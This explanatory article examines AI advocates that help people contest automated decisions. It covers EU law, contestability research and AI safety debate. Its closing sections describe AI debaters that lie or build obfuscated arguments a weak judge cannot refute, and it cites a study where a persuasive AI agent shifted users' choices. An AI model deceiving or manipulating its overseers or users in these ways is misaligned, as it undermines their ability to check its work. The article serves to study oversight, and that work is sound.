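# AI advocates for people contesting automated decisions

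## The right to contest an automated decision and the proposal of an AI advocate

An AI advocate is an AI system that prepares or conducts a person's challenge to a decision that software has made about them. Companies and public bodies use such software to refuse credit, allocate benefits, screen job applicants and remove social media posts. The law in the European Union and some other places gives the affected person a right to dispute the result. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that people should have their own capable AI systems to help them use that right. The proposal comes mainly from consumer law and research on "contestable" AI, and it is closely related to AI safety research on how people can supervise systems they do not fully understand.

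### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court papers, had a good credit score, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She went to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor properly explained why it could not.

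The court responsible for enforcing the ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to hand over, and the CJEU answered in February 2025. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

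An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely. The decision-maker is the company or public body that uses the software and answers for its output. In this case, one company calculated the creditworthiness and another refused the contract. The CJEU had dealt with that arrangement in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

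An explanation gives CK the reason for her result. Contestation means arguing that the result was wrong or unfair and asking the decision-maker to change it. People often confuse the two. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows the reason for the decision, but she cannot verify the score or produce evidence against it. Contestation also differs from what computer scientists call recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes her own circumstances to get a better one, for instance by paying off a loan before she applies again. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that research on explaining AI has mostly served recourse. If CK's credit standing was already good, advice on improving it was no use to her.

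### What Article 22(3) guarantees

The right to contest appears in Article 22 of the GDPR, which GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces in full. The article begins with a general right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. This general right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

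For the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the decision-maker to take suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to have a human on the decision-maker's side intervene, give their point of view, and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a statute authorises; the statute must contain its own safeguards. Public bodies are likely to rely on statutes, so a benefits claimant cannot assume that she has the same minimum protections as a bank customer. The word "solely" also excludes decisions that an official actually makes with the help of software.

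The GDPR also does not specify how a contest should run. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that guidance on the article points to an internal review by the decision-maker but does not set out the form of the review. Whoever rules on the challenge may therefore be an employee of the company that made the decision.

The wording of Article 22 may change. The United Kingdom has already replaced it with its own Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. In the EU, the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems, and the European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects that the amendment could make automation lawful merely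 because a company's business model depends on it, as Vorniceanu reports in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026). The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

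Under the member states' text, as described in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a person's request for their data as excessive if it can show an abusive intention, for example where the person sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This matters for AI advocates in particular because software makes near-identical requests very easy to send, and a company receiving them may find it hard to tell persistence from abuse.

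The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22(3), and Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that it should have one. American proposals had focused on governing whole systems in advance, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban want to add an individual right modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state must give people a fair procedure before it takes away something important. They argue that this right would fit a long American tradition, and they extend it to decisions by private companies.

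Their article also tries to work out what a right to contest looks like in practice by arranging existing schemes along two axes. The first is whether a scheme sets precise rules, with fixed steps and deadlines, or a standard that demands a fair process and leaves the details open. The second is whether it provides only a procedure or also creates substantive rights, so that the law defines what counts as a wrong outcome. The combinations give four archetypes. Besides the GDPR, they examine the American notice-and-takedown scheme for online copyright, the American law on disputed credit card charges, and the European "right to be forgotten".

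The second axis matters most for someone like CK. A cardholder who disputes a charge knows that it is wrong if she did not buy the item or the amount is incorrect. Article 22(3) gives CK a right to contest her credit assessment but does not specify what would make the assessment wrong, so she has to work that out herself.

### Where the right runs out

To use a right to contest a decision, a person must be able to find grounds for a challenge. Stewart identifies five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons for the decision, or no evidence with which to test those reasons. She may have no forum in which to present her evidence, or the forum's reviewers may follow no clear criteria. Finally, she may win but get no correction, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. Stewart argues that most regulation and research deals only with the lack of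 reasons.

To see where challenges failed, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people disputed decisions that involved an algorithm. Among the cases that had ended, people got a favourable outcome in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. The difference is striking but should not carry much weight, because eleven cases are few, a single researcher did all the coding, and people with strong evidence are the most likely to sue and to settle well. Stewart acknowledges this and uses the figures to identify where litigated cases fail, without claiming that access would have changed the other outcomes. The figures do fit the ordinary expectation that people who cannot show anything about how a system treated them will lose.

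Complexity makes the problem worse, because even a good explanation may not contain grounds for contesting a decision. A common kind of explanation, the counterfactual, states what change in a person's data would have produced a different result. This is close to what the CJEU suggested for CK. Suppose CK learns that the company would have accepted her if her income had been slightly lower. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such an explanation, even combined with the sound intuition that a lower income should not help an applicant, proves only that the model errs in her case or a similar one. The model may have been wrong to accept the hypothetical poorer applicant, not to refuse CK. She could therefore receive the kind of explanation the court had in mind and still be unable to show that her own refusal was a mistake. Proof that the company held false data about her, for instance, would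 be better evidence, but somebody has to know to look for it, and companies have little incentive to supply evidence against their own decisions.

People also face practical obstacles. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of one's rights among the things that keep people from appealing in court. For private companies, they cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a platform's decision to take down content or act against an account. Users often found no instructions for appealing, and some complained that they never got a reply. A large company faces none of these difficulties, because it has lawyers, engineers and the records, and it handles thousands of similar disputes while the customer handles one.

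### AI on the consumer's side

The best-known proposal to give that customer an AI system of her own comes from a group of lawyers and computer scientists, most of them based in Italy, which includes Marco Lippi, Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and Giovanni Sartor. *Consumer protection requires artificial intelligence*, a short comment by Lippi, Contissa, Lagioia and colleagues (2019), argues that technology companies have grown powerful through data and machine learning, and that automated tools could empower consumers as well. *The Force Awakens*, by Lippi, Contissa and colleagues (2020), gives the full argument.

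The paper starts from the problem that consumer law often fails even where its content is good, because consumers do not know the law, do not know what companies are doing, or cannot act on what they know. New legislation alone does not fix this. Consumers also need practical power, and AI can supply some of it as a "counter-power" to the AI that companies already use. The term covers AI that benefits only the consumer, such as an assistant that warns a reader that an advertisement may be unfair, and excludes AI that may benefit both sides, such as a personalised book advertisement. The paper describes three uses: checking whether companies obey consumer law, helping people to exercise their rights, and strengthening consumers in ways that do not depend on legal rights, such as gathering information about prices and product reviews.

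Their working example is CLAUDETTE, a program that reads online terms of service and flags clauses that may be unlawful. Legal experts first label the potentially unfair clauses in a collection of contracts. A statistical classifier then learns from the wording and grammar of the labelled sentences how to identify such clauses in new contracts. The group's own study of contracts showed the need for such a tool, finding that all the big online platforms used unfair terms although the law forbids them. The group suggests this is probably because enforcement agencies lack the staff to read everything.

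Lippi and colleagues describe several obstacles to their proposal. Experts had to label the training data by hand, which was slow and expensive. Much of the relevant data was not public, and consumer organisations could not afford the computing power. They also lacked people who could build the systems. Lippi and colleagues did not expect the commercial sector to pay for the research, so they called for public funding, and they thought consumers would first have to learn that the problem and the tools existed. They also warned that a platform that pooled consumers' complaints would hold large amounts of sensitive data and would itself threaten privacy. CLAUDETTE had learned to recognise unfair clauses but had no representation of the law that makes them unfair, and a system of this kind can flag a clause but cannot argue the point with a company's lawyer.

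The shortages of training data and specialist builders matter less than they did in 2020, because general-purpose language models can now read a contract and write a reasoned letter about it without a purpose-built collection of labelled clauses. Funding and privacy remain open problems, and so does access to evidence, which the contract example tends to obscure. CLAUDETTE needs only the terms of service, which every customer can read. A credit model sits on the company's computers, and an advocate challenging its output needs records, test results or comparable cases that the company controls. Lippi and colleagues touch on this when they cite earlier proposals for "AI programs that examine AI programs", but none of the tools they review had been built to challenge a decision about an individual.

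### Three forms of advocate

AI advocates vary considerably in how much they do, so an objection to one kind may not apply to another.

The most modest kind of AI advocate drafts complaints. The person describes her problem and uploads the refusal letter, and the system explains the letter, points out what might be wrong and writes a complaint. She edits it if she wants to and sends it in her own name. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes something similar for disputes with American government agencies. An AI interface that explains an agency's decision could also tell the claimant which deadlines apply and what further evidence would strengthen an appeal, which would help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Under the proposal, the system would not recommend whether and how to appeal, because that might count as practising law without a licence. The system would also belong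 to the agency, so safeguards would have to keep the agency from using it to discourage appeals. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, by contrast, have argued for agents that answer to the user and not to a platform.

A more active form of AI advocate files the challenge and answers the replies on the user's instructions. Lippi and colleagues imagine an app that tells the user it has found five potentially unfair clauses and offers to send the details to the supervisory authority. In another example, the app finds a clause that binds her to private arbitration and offers to send the company her opt-out. In CK's case, such an advocate might request her data from Dun & Bradstreet, read the response, and ask her before sending a formal objection.

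The most autonomous advocate would conduct the dispute alone. It would choose the grounds, respond to the decision-maker's arguments and perhaps accept or reject a settlement, and the person would learn the outcome afterwards. The app that Lippi and colleagues imagine is partly like this, since the user can set it always to send complaints without asking. The software then applies her one choice about a type of case to disputes she may never hear of.

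With each successive form, the person has less control over the argument and the institution faces more uncertainty. A drafted letter comes from a customer who has signed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that when an agent makes contact by itself, the organisation does not know who the customer is, whether she authorised the agent, how far its authority extends, or whether it is the same agent she configured. The paper proposes turning away every unregistered agent. This would protect both companies and customers from impostor agents, which could do customers real damage. It would also give a company a respectable reason to refuse an unwelcome complaint, unless registration were cheap and run by someone other than the company.

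A person can read a drafted letter before sending it, but may not be able to tell whether its grounds for contesting the decision are good. Most people have no way to check a claim that a credit model violated a principle of data protection law, for example, so their decision to send the letter adds little assurance that the claim is correct.

### The same idea from two directions

Research on contestability grew out of concern for people affected by automated decisions, including concerns about discrimination, dignity, and officials who use a score to avoid responsibility. When Australia's government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI, Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 public submissions that mentioned it. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals and expected much the same procedures as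 for human decisions.

Several scholars want more than an appeal after the fact. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, reads the right in Article 22(3) as the top of a series of tools available to the person, and as a principle for how engineers should build the system. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) similarly argues that transparency has serious limits in professions such as medicine and law, and that designers should build systems that professionals can challenge. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) sketches AI agents that put forward a claim, take criticism and revise it, so that people can inspect and change the decision along the way. All three proposals would have the system answer objections without requiring anyone to understand it completely.

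AI safety researchers arrived at a similar idea from a different concern. They expect AI systems to produce work that human supervisors cannot fully check, such as a long proof or a large codebase, and they fear that errors or deliberate deception by the system will go unnoticed. Research on how to supervise such systems is called scalable oversight. One of its best-known proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a less capable judge. Researchers hope the judge will not need to follow everything, because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

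A dispute in which the affected person has an AI advocate partly resembles this. A second capable system attacks the output of a system that nobody outside can follow, and a judge of limited ability decides. But in a safety experiment, the researchers normally set up both sides, give them comparable resources and want the truth to come out. In a credit dispute, each side brings its own system, and the company wants to win and may be able to afford a much better one. It also holds most of the evidence and may employ the judge. Experimenters can also choose questions with known answers and count how often the judge gets them right, but a refused contract usually has no known answer. Because the phone company refused CK a contract at €10 a month, nobody will find out whether she would have paid.

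The comparison still shows a difficulty that the literature on consumer empowerment mostly overlooks. CK could not check the credit assessment, and she could not check a capable AI advocate's reasoning either. The advocate would also have ample opportunity to influence her, since it would know her finances and her grievance in detail. In the experiment behind *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI agent argued for a particular outcome and adapted its case to the participant's personal context. Participants clearly noticed the adaptation, but their rankings still moved towards the agent's. That agent was trying to persuade its user, whereas an advocate is supposed to persuade somebody else on the user's behalf. But an advocate also has to tell its user whether her case is strong and whether to accept an offer, and knowing that the advice is tailored to her may not protect her from its influence.

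People have long depended on lawyers whose reasoning they cannot check, but they have some protection because a lawyer owes duties to the client and can lose the licence to practise. An AI advocate has no comparable safeguards unless someone creates them. It might get CK her phone contract and get the next thousand customers a proper review of their files. But it might also leave them dependent on a second system that they understand no better than the first, so it is unclear whether the proposal would restore fairness or only shift their dependence.

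## How an advocate builds a case against a decision system

An AI advocate starts from a refusal and has to produce a ground of challenge, which is a specific claim, backed by evidence, that the decision was wrong. To do this, it must work out what the decision-maker decided and under which rule, obtain the person's data, look for errors, test the system if it can, and compare the result with similar cases. A capable language model can already do much of the reading and drafting, but the evidence is harder to obtain.

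### Reading the decision and finding the rule

The advocate first reads the refusal letter and anything else the person has received to find the stated reasons, the deadline for objecting and the name of whoever is responsible. The name can be hard to establish because the company that sends the refusal may have relied on another company's score, as CK's phone company did with Dun & Bradstreet. If the letter does not mention the scoring company, the advocate may send its objection to a firm that cannot correct the score.

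Companies also dispute who is responsible. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes over AI systems. In one, job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its clients made the hiring decisions. The court rejected that argument, but the case is still unresolved, which Pi and colleagues attribute partly to responsibility being spread across one vendor and many employers.

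Next, the advocate tries to state the rule behind the refusal, using the letter, any published criteria and whatever explanation the decision-maker has given. This is easy if a benefits office applies a written income limit, since the advocate can quote the limit and check the claimant's income against it. A company's credit model, trained on past loans, contains no written rule to quote. It turns dozens or hundreds of facts about a person into a score, and the company refuses anyone whose score is too low. The closest an outsider is likely to get to a rule is an explanation that the company produces afterwards with software made for the purpose.

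### Why the company's explanation is weak evidence

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the value of a post-hoc explanation depends on the interests of whoever provides it. Everyone involved wants the most informative explanation when engineers debug their own model, but a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may contest it does best with an explanation that gives her no grounds to challenge it.

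The bank can do this without lying. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among several defensible explanations. They ran four explanation methods on the same model and the same person, using a dataset with 12 facts about each individual. SHAP gave a large weight to the first fact, while DiCE gave the largest weight to the ninth. A company can also influence the explanation by changing the method's settings, the group of people it compares the customer with, or the exact shape of the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal. Someone who sees only the finished explanation cannot detect these choices.

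Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands of euros and subtracting 10 if they live in a postcode where many people default. It lends to anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant who earns €28,000 and lives in such a postcode scores 18, so the lender refuses her. The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her with an income of €35,000, or that it would have accepted her at an address outside those postcodes, where she would have scored 28.

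Methods such as SHAP, which divide a score among the facts behind it, give the lender a similar choice, because the lender can choose the reference group against which they measure the applicant. Suppose all applicants together earn €40,000 on average and lose an average of 1 point for their postcodes. Their average score is 39, which is 21 points above hers. Income accounts for 12 of those points and the postcode for 9, so income looks like the main reason for the refusal. If the lender instead compares her only with applicants her own age, who earn €30,000 on average and also lose 1 point, the gap is 11 points. Income accounts for 2 of those and the postcode still for 9, so the postcode looks like the main reason.

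All of these explanations fit the model exactly, but they suggest different grounds for a challenge. An advocate that reads the income explanation will check whether the lender recorded the customer's income correctly or missed a second job. An advocate that reads the postcode explanation may ask whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity, which could lead to a discrimination claim on behalf of many customers. A lender that would rather dispute individual incomes than face a discrimination claim can send every customer the income explanation.

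Bordt and colleagues also point out that people have more reason to explain themselves honestly if they expect to deal with the same listener again. A bank has little such reason with a customer it refuses once. It might have more with an advocate that handled thousands of its refusals, because the advocate could notice if the bank kept citing income to people who would have got the loan if they had lived elsewhere. The advocate would have to pool its clients' files to notice this, which carries the privacy risk that Lippi and colleagues warned about.

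### Evidence that can justify changing a decision

If the company's explanation is a poor basis for a challenge, the advocate needs a better one. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, in which a person accepts the lender's prediction that she would not have repaid, from contestation, in which she claims that she would have.

One of their examples shows that an explanation can fail both purposes. They trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found an applicant to whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have granted a loan of 1,382. Asking for 38 more would have got her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it. Pointing out this inconsistency would not help her contest the refusal either, since the mistake may again be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately picked the refused applicant whose decision was easiest to flip. Their model also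 performed poorly, as it was right 68% of the time on data where approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example therefore shows that such results can happen, but not that they are common.

Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision-maker's own standards to determine what would justify changing a decision, because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation and few to reach a court. A lender, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay but cannot know in advance who they are, so it sets a threshold τ and aims to lend when p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that a person with characteristics x will repay. In practice it has only an estimate of that probability, p̂, and a record of the person's characteristics, x̃, so it lends when p̂(x̃) > τ. The decision can therefore be wrong because the record is false, the estimate is inaccurate, or the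 characteristics leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination and other ethical objections.

The advocate looks for false data by requesting the person's file and checking it against their payslips, bank statements and other documents. It might find an outdated job status, a debt listed twice, or a court judgment against somebody with the same name. The company can obstruct this check by sending only the information the person provided, leaving out what it bought from others or calculated.

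An error must also have changed the result. To show this, the advocate needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, which lets a person submit a limited number of alternative inputs to the model and see the results. If the applicant can prove her true data and the same model accepts them, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard, and the lender could defend it only by questioning its own model. This is the strongest of the three grounds because it requires no argument about how the model should work. What-if access would also have helped the applicant in the example above, since two queries, one with a higher income and one with a different postcode, would have revealed both explanations. Companies may refuse this access, arguing that the results expose proprietary information.

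To show that a model is arbitrary, an advocate would like to compare its client with people who had nearly the same data and got the loan. The lender holds those files but cannot simply hand them over, because they contain other customers' private information. A difference in treatment may also be justified. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two otherwise similar applicants aged 17 and 18, where only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

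An advocate could compare different models that the developer might have trained. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them accept the applicant. If the right decision is to accept her, 70 of the models are wrong, and if the right decision is to refuse her, 30 are wrong. The lender's method therefore gets her case wrong at least 30% of the time.

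Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can warrant a reversal, but it seems weaker than a proven error in the data. The 30% is a property of the lender's method of training models, and if refusing this applicant was right, it was right however many other models would have accepted her. Large disagreement among the models is a good reason for a person to review the case, but only the company can produce this evidence, and it would have to pay to train the extra models.

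**Missing facts.** The advocate can also present facts that the model did not use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, she can produce her drafts and the version history. This evidence is the easiest of the three to obtain because the advocate can collect it from its own client without the decision-maker's cooperation.

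The argument for accepting new evidence is that decisions should take account of all the evidence available. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, using additional information about people never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but their proof assumes that the decision-maker has that information about everyone. An advocate will submit only facts that help its client, so a careful reviewer has reason to discount them somewhat. The lender is also unlikely to have a model that can calculate how much a new fact matters, so the advocate has to argue for its importance.

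Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to much of this evidence. They acknowledge that their account works best when the decision-maker is willing to correct its mistakes, and they leave open who would supply the evidence when it is unwilling.

### What stopped trained advocates

Criminal defence lawyers in the United States have dealt with uncooperative opponents for years. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people between December 2022 and August 2023 about challenging software that police and prosecutors use. Thirteen were public defenders, who represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer, and the others were technical or legal specialists who worked with them. The interviews were mostly about facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Jin and Salehi asked about past cases and sometimes used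 sketches of possible tests to prompt discussion, then coded the transcripts for common themes.

Some obstacles came from a lack of knowledge or time. A traditional DNA test estimates how rare a matching profile is in the population, whereas the newer programs calculate how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than another. Laboratory reports gave the newer kind of figure without naming the program, and lawyers who did not know the difference failed to notice there was software to challenge. Independent experts were scarce, and in one defender's jurisdiction the court paid them only at the end of the case. Many defenders were also overloaded.

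A capable AI advocate would remove much of this difficulty. It could recognise the unfamiliar statistic, explain it to the lawyer and list the records to request, all at little cost. It might also help with judges and jurors who, according to the defenders, treated a very large number in a DNA report as certainty. But some defenders thought judges deferred to the police for other reasons, including fear of not being reappointed, and a clearer explanation would not change that.

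The defence was also refused access to information, and an AI advocate would face the same obstacle even though it could write better requests and send them sooner. Several participants believed that police concealed their use of facial recognition and told the defence only that an eyewitness had identified the client. Companies claimed that source code, and even descriptions of how a program worked, were trade secrets. One company required experts to sign a non-disclosure agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped them from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. Some laboratories tested only the prosecution's hypothesis, and some told the prosecutor when the defence asked for another test.

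Sometimes the evidence did not exist. One participant asked a software company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another described police who were required to save only a screenshot of the first eight facial recognition matches, although the system returned about 200. An advocate cannot examine the unsaved matches. It could run new tests on a copy of the program, but getting a copy again depends on access.

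The rules of procedure could also prevent a challenge. Police often described a facial recognition match as an investigative lead, and because prosecutors did not present it at trial, the defence could not ask for a hearing on its reliability. In other cases, when defenders came close to examining the software, the prosecutor or the company withdrew the evidence, or the prosecutor offered an attractive plea deal. These outcomes helped the client but left the software untested for the next one. Pi and colleagues describe something similar in Arkansas, where the state refunded individual home care recipients but resisted an audit of the algorithm that had cut their hours. Better advocates may make such settlements more common, since a company that receives a strong complaint can settle it cheaply and avoid having its system examined.

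Jin and Salehi cannot say how common each obstacle is, because they interviewed a small group recruited through a professional mailing list and personal contacts. They also heard only the defence's side, so the laboratories and companies may have had reasons that the defenders did not know. Still, these professionals could ask a judge to order disclosure. A customer writing to a phone company cannot do that unless she sues, so refusals of access are likely to be a greater obstacle for her.

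### Drafting the ground of challenge

The advocate then has to turn the errors, test results and documents it has collected into a claim and a request for a specific correction. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes challenges to a result, to the reasoning behind it, and to the whole model. In its hypothetical example, a lender lends only to people with continuous employment, and treats employment as continuous only if the applicant has a job and has taken no career breaks.

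An applicant who took parental leave could object to a lender's refusal without knowing the rules behind it. If she learns the rules, she can object more specifically that the lender should not have counted her leave as a career break. If the lender told her only that career breaks had counted against her, her objection would be weaker because she would not know how they had led to the refusal. A regulator could object to the lender's definition of continuous employment as it applies to every applicant.

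Leofante and colleagues propose handling such disputes with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasons as separate arguments and records which arguments attack which others. The parental leave dispute might contain four arguments:

- A: The lender should refuse the loan because the applicant's employment was not continuous.
- B: Her only break was parental leave, which should not count. This attacks A.
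- C: The lender's file contains no record of parental leave. This attacks B.
- D: A letter from her employer confirms the leave. This attacks C.

One common method accepts an argument if the arguments already accepted defeat everything that attacks it. Nothing attacks D, so the method accepts D and rejects C. It then accepts B and rejects A, so the lender's reason for refusing her fails. Without the letter, the method would accept C and reject B, and the refusal would stand. The advocate therefore needs the letter before it files the challenge, and it can work this out in advance. A judge could also check four short arguments much more easily than a long brief.

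The method calculates what follows from the attacks, but not whether they are justified. The lender may reply that parental leave should count as a break, and the parties would then have to settle that under the law or the lender's own policy. The method also needs reasons in a form that somebody can attack, and a lender with a complicated credit model may offer none. Leofante and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had solved several parts of the problem separately but still had to build complete systems. They also observed that earlier work had almost always assumed a human challenger, whereas their scheme allows another AI system to be the challenger.

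If the decision-maker refuses access to the evidence, the advocate can challenge the decision on the ground of that refusal. When Idaho cut the budgets of people who received care through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, the state claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret. As Pi and colleagues recount, the recipients then argued that the state had denied them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. Teachers in Houston, who at first could not examine the proprietary model that rated their performance, also relied on due process and obtained a favourable settlement. The advocate can bring such a challenge without understanding the model. It works better against public bodies than private companies, because the constitutional right to due process binds the state.

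Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had attracted public attention and stopped adding cases when no new patterns appeared, so their collection cannot show how often any ground succeeds. An advocate can use it to anticipate how institutions will respond. Besides keeping their systems secret, institutions denied responsibility, denied or minimised the harm, tried to restrict who could challenge them, defended the algorithm as the better choice, or made small concessions and delayed the rest. Some gave way quickly. The British government dropped its algorithm for school exam grades the same year the dispute arose, when the harm was obvious and it could use teachers' assessments instead. In Idaho, the recipients won a court-ordered replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it by 2026.

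## How debate between AI systems could help a weaker judge

The judge who hears an advocate's challenge may understand the decision system no better than the affected person does. If the decision-maker responds with a capable AI system of its own, the judge has to choose between two arguments and may be unable to fully check either. AI safety researchers have studied a controlled version of this problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other, and gave reasons to think that a judge could learn the truth from debaters far more capable than the judge.

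### The rules of the game

In the game, two AI systems each answer the same question, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system won, for example by picking the one that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum: one system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

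Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one system expects that nothing more it says would change the judge's mind.

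The judge hears only a small part of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. Good debaters pick the most important objection, then the best reply to it, and the judge follows that single line of argument. To keep the debate on that line, a system loses if it abandons its answer for a new one. It also loses if any one of its arguments is flawed.

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They illustrate this with a photograph of a cat that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. A debater who claims it shows a dog has to explain away the cat's green eye, and might call it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Each lie requires further lies that must fit the rest of the picture, and the honest debater needs to find only one that does not. Irving and colleagues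 leave it to experiments to determine whether this also holds for harder subjects.

If debate does favour honest answers, systems that practise against copies of themselves should learn to give them. People could then use a trained system's answers without holding a debate each time. The 2018 proposal is therefore mainly a method for training AI systems, not for settling individual disputes.

### Why a weak judge can be enough

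Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

A weaker judge working alone can answer only the questions it can work out directly. If one AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a timetable with no clashes. Adding an opponent extends the range again, because the judge can now test whether a proposal survives the best objection to it. Each further reply extends it more. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any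 problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that this class is much larger than the class the judge could solve alone.

One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers below an enormous number. The judge could never count them, but one debater can state the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test whether that last number is prime.

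The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final question. Because of these assumptions, Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. The theorem shows that the judge's weakness need not limit what a debate can settle, but leaves open whether real systems and people come close to meeting the assumptions.

### A refusal with 64 steps

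The same halving method could apply to an automated decision. Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant after 64 recorded steps, each using results from earlier ones. Step 23 copies a debt of €1,200 from her credit file as €12,000, and every other step is correct. A proposer argues that the software calculated correctly, a critic argues that it did not, and the judge has time to check one step.

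The proposer states the software's figures after step 32. The critic has repeated the calculation and got different figures, so it says the error lies in steps 1 to 32. The proposer then gives the result after step 16. The critic accepts it, so the error must lie in steps 17 to 32. The next splits narrow the dispute to steps 17 to 24, then 21 to 24, then 23 and 24, and the sixth leaves only step 23. The judge opens the credit file, reads €1,200 and rules for the critic. If the software had made no error, a critic who claimed otherwise would have led the judge to a correct step and lost.

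Longer calculations add little to the judge's work, since a million steps need only 20 splits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this work by counting the bits, or single yes-or-no values, that the judge has to read. In a version of the game where the proposer writes down every result and the critic disputes one, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a calculation with s basic operations. For 64 operations, that is at most nine bits: six to identify the disputed operation and three for its two inputs and its result. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

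All of this depends on whether the critic can identify which half contains the error. Here, the critic could repeat the lender's calculation and see where the figures diverged.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe having people debate physics problems before human judges. They noticed that dishonest debaters could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

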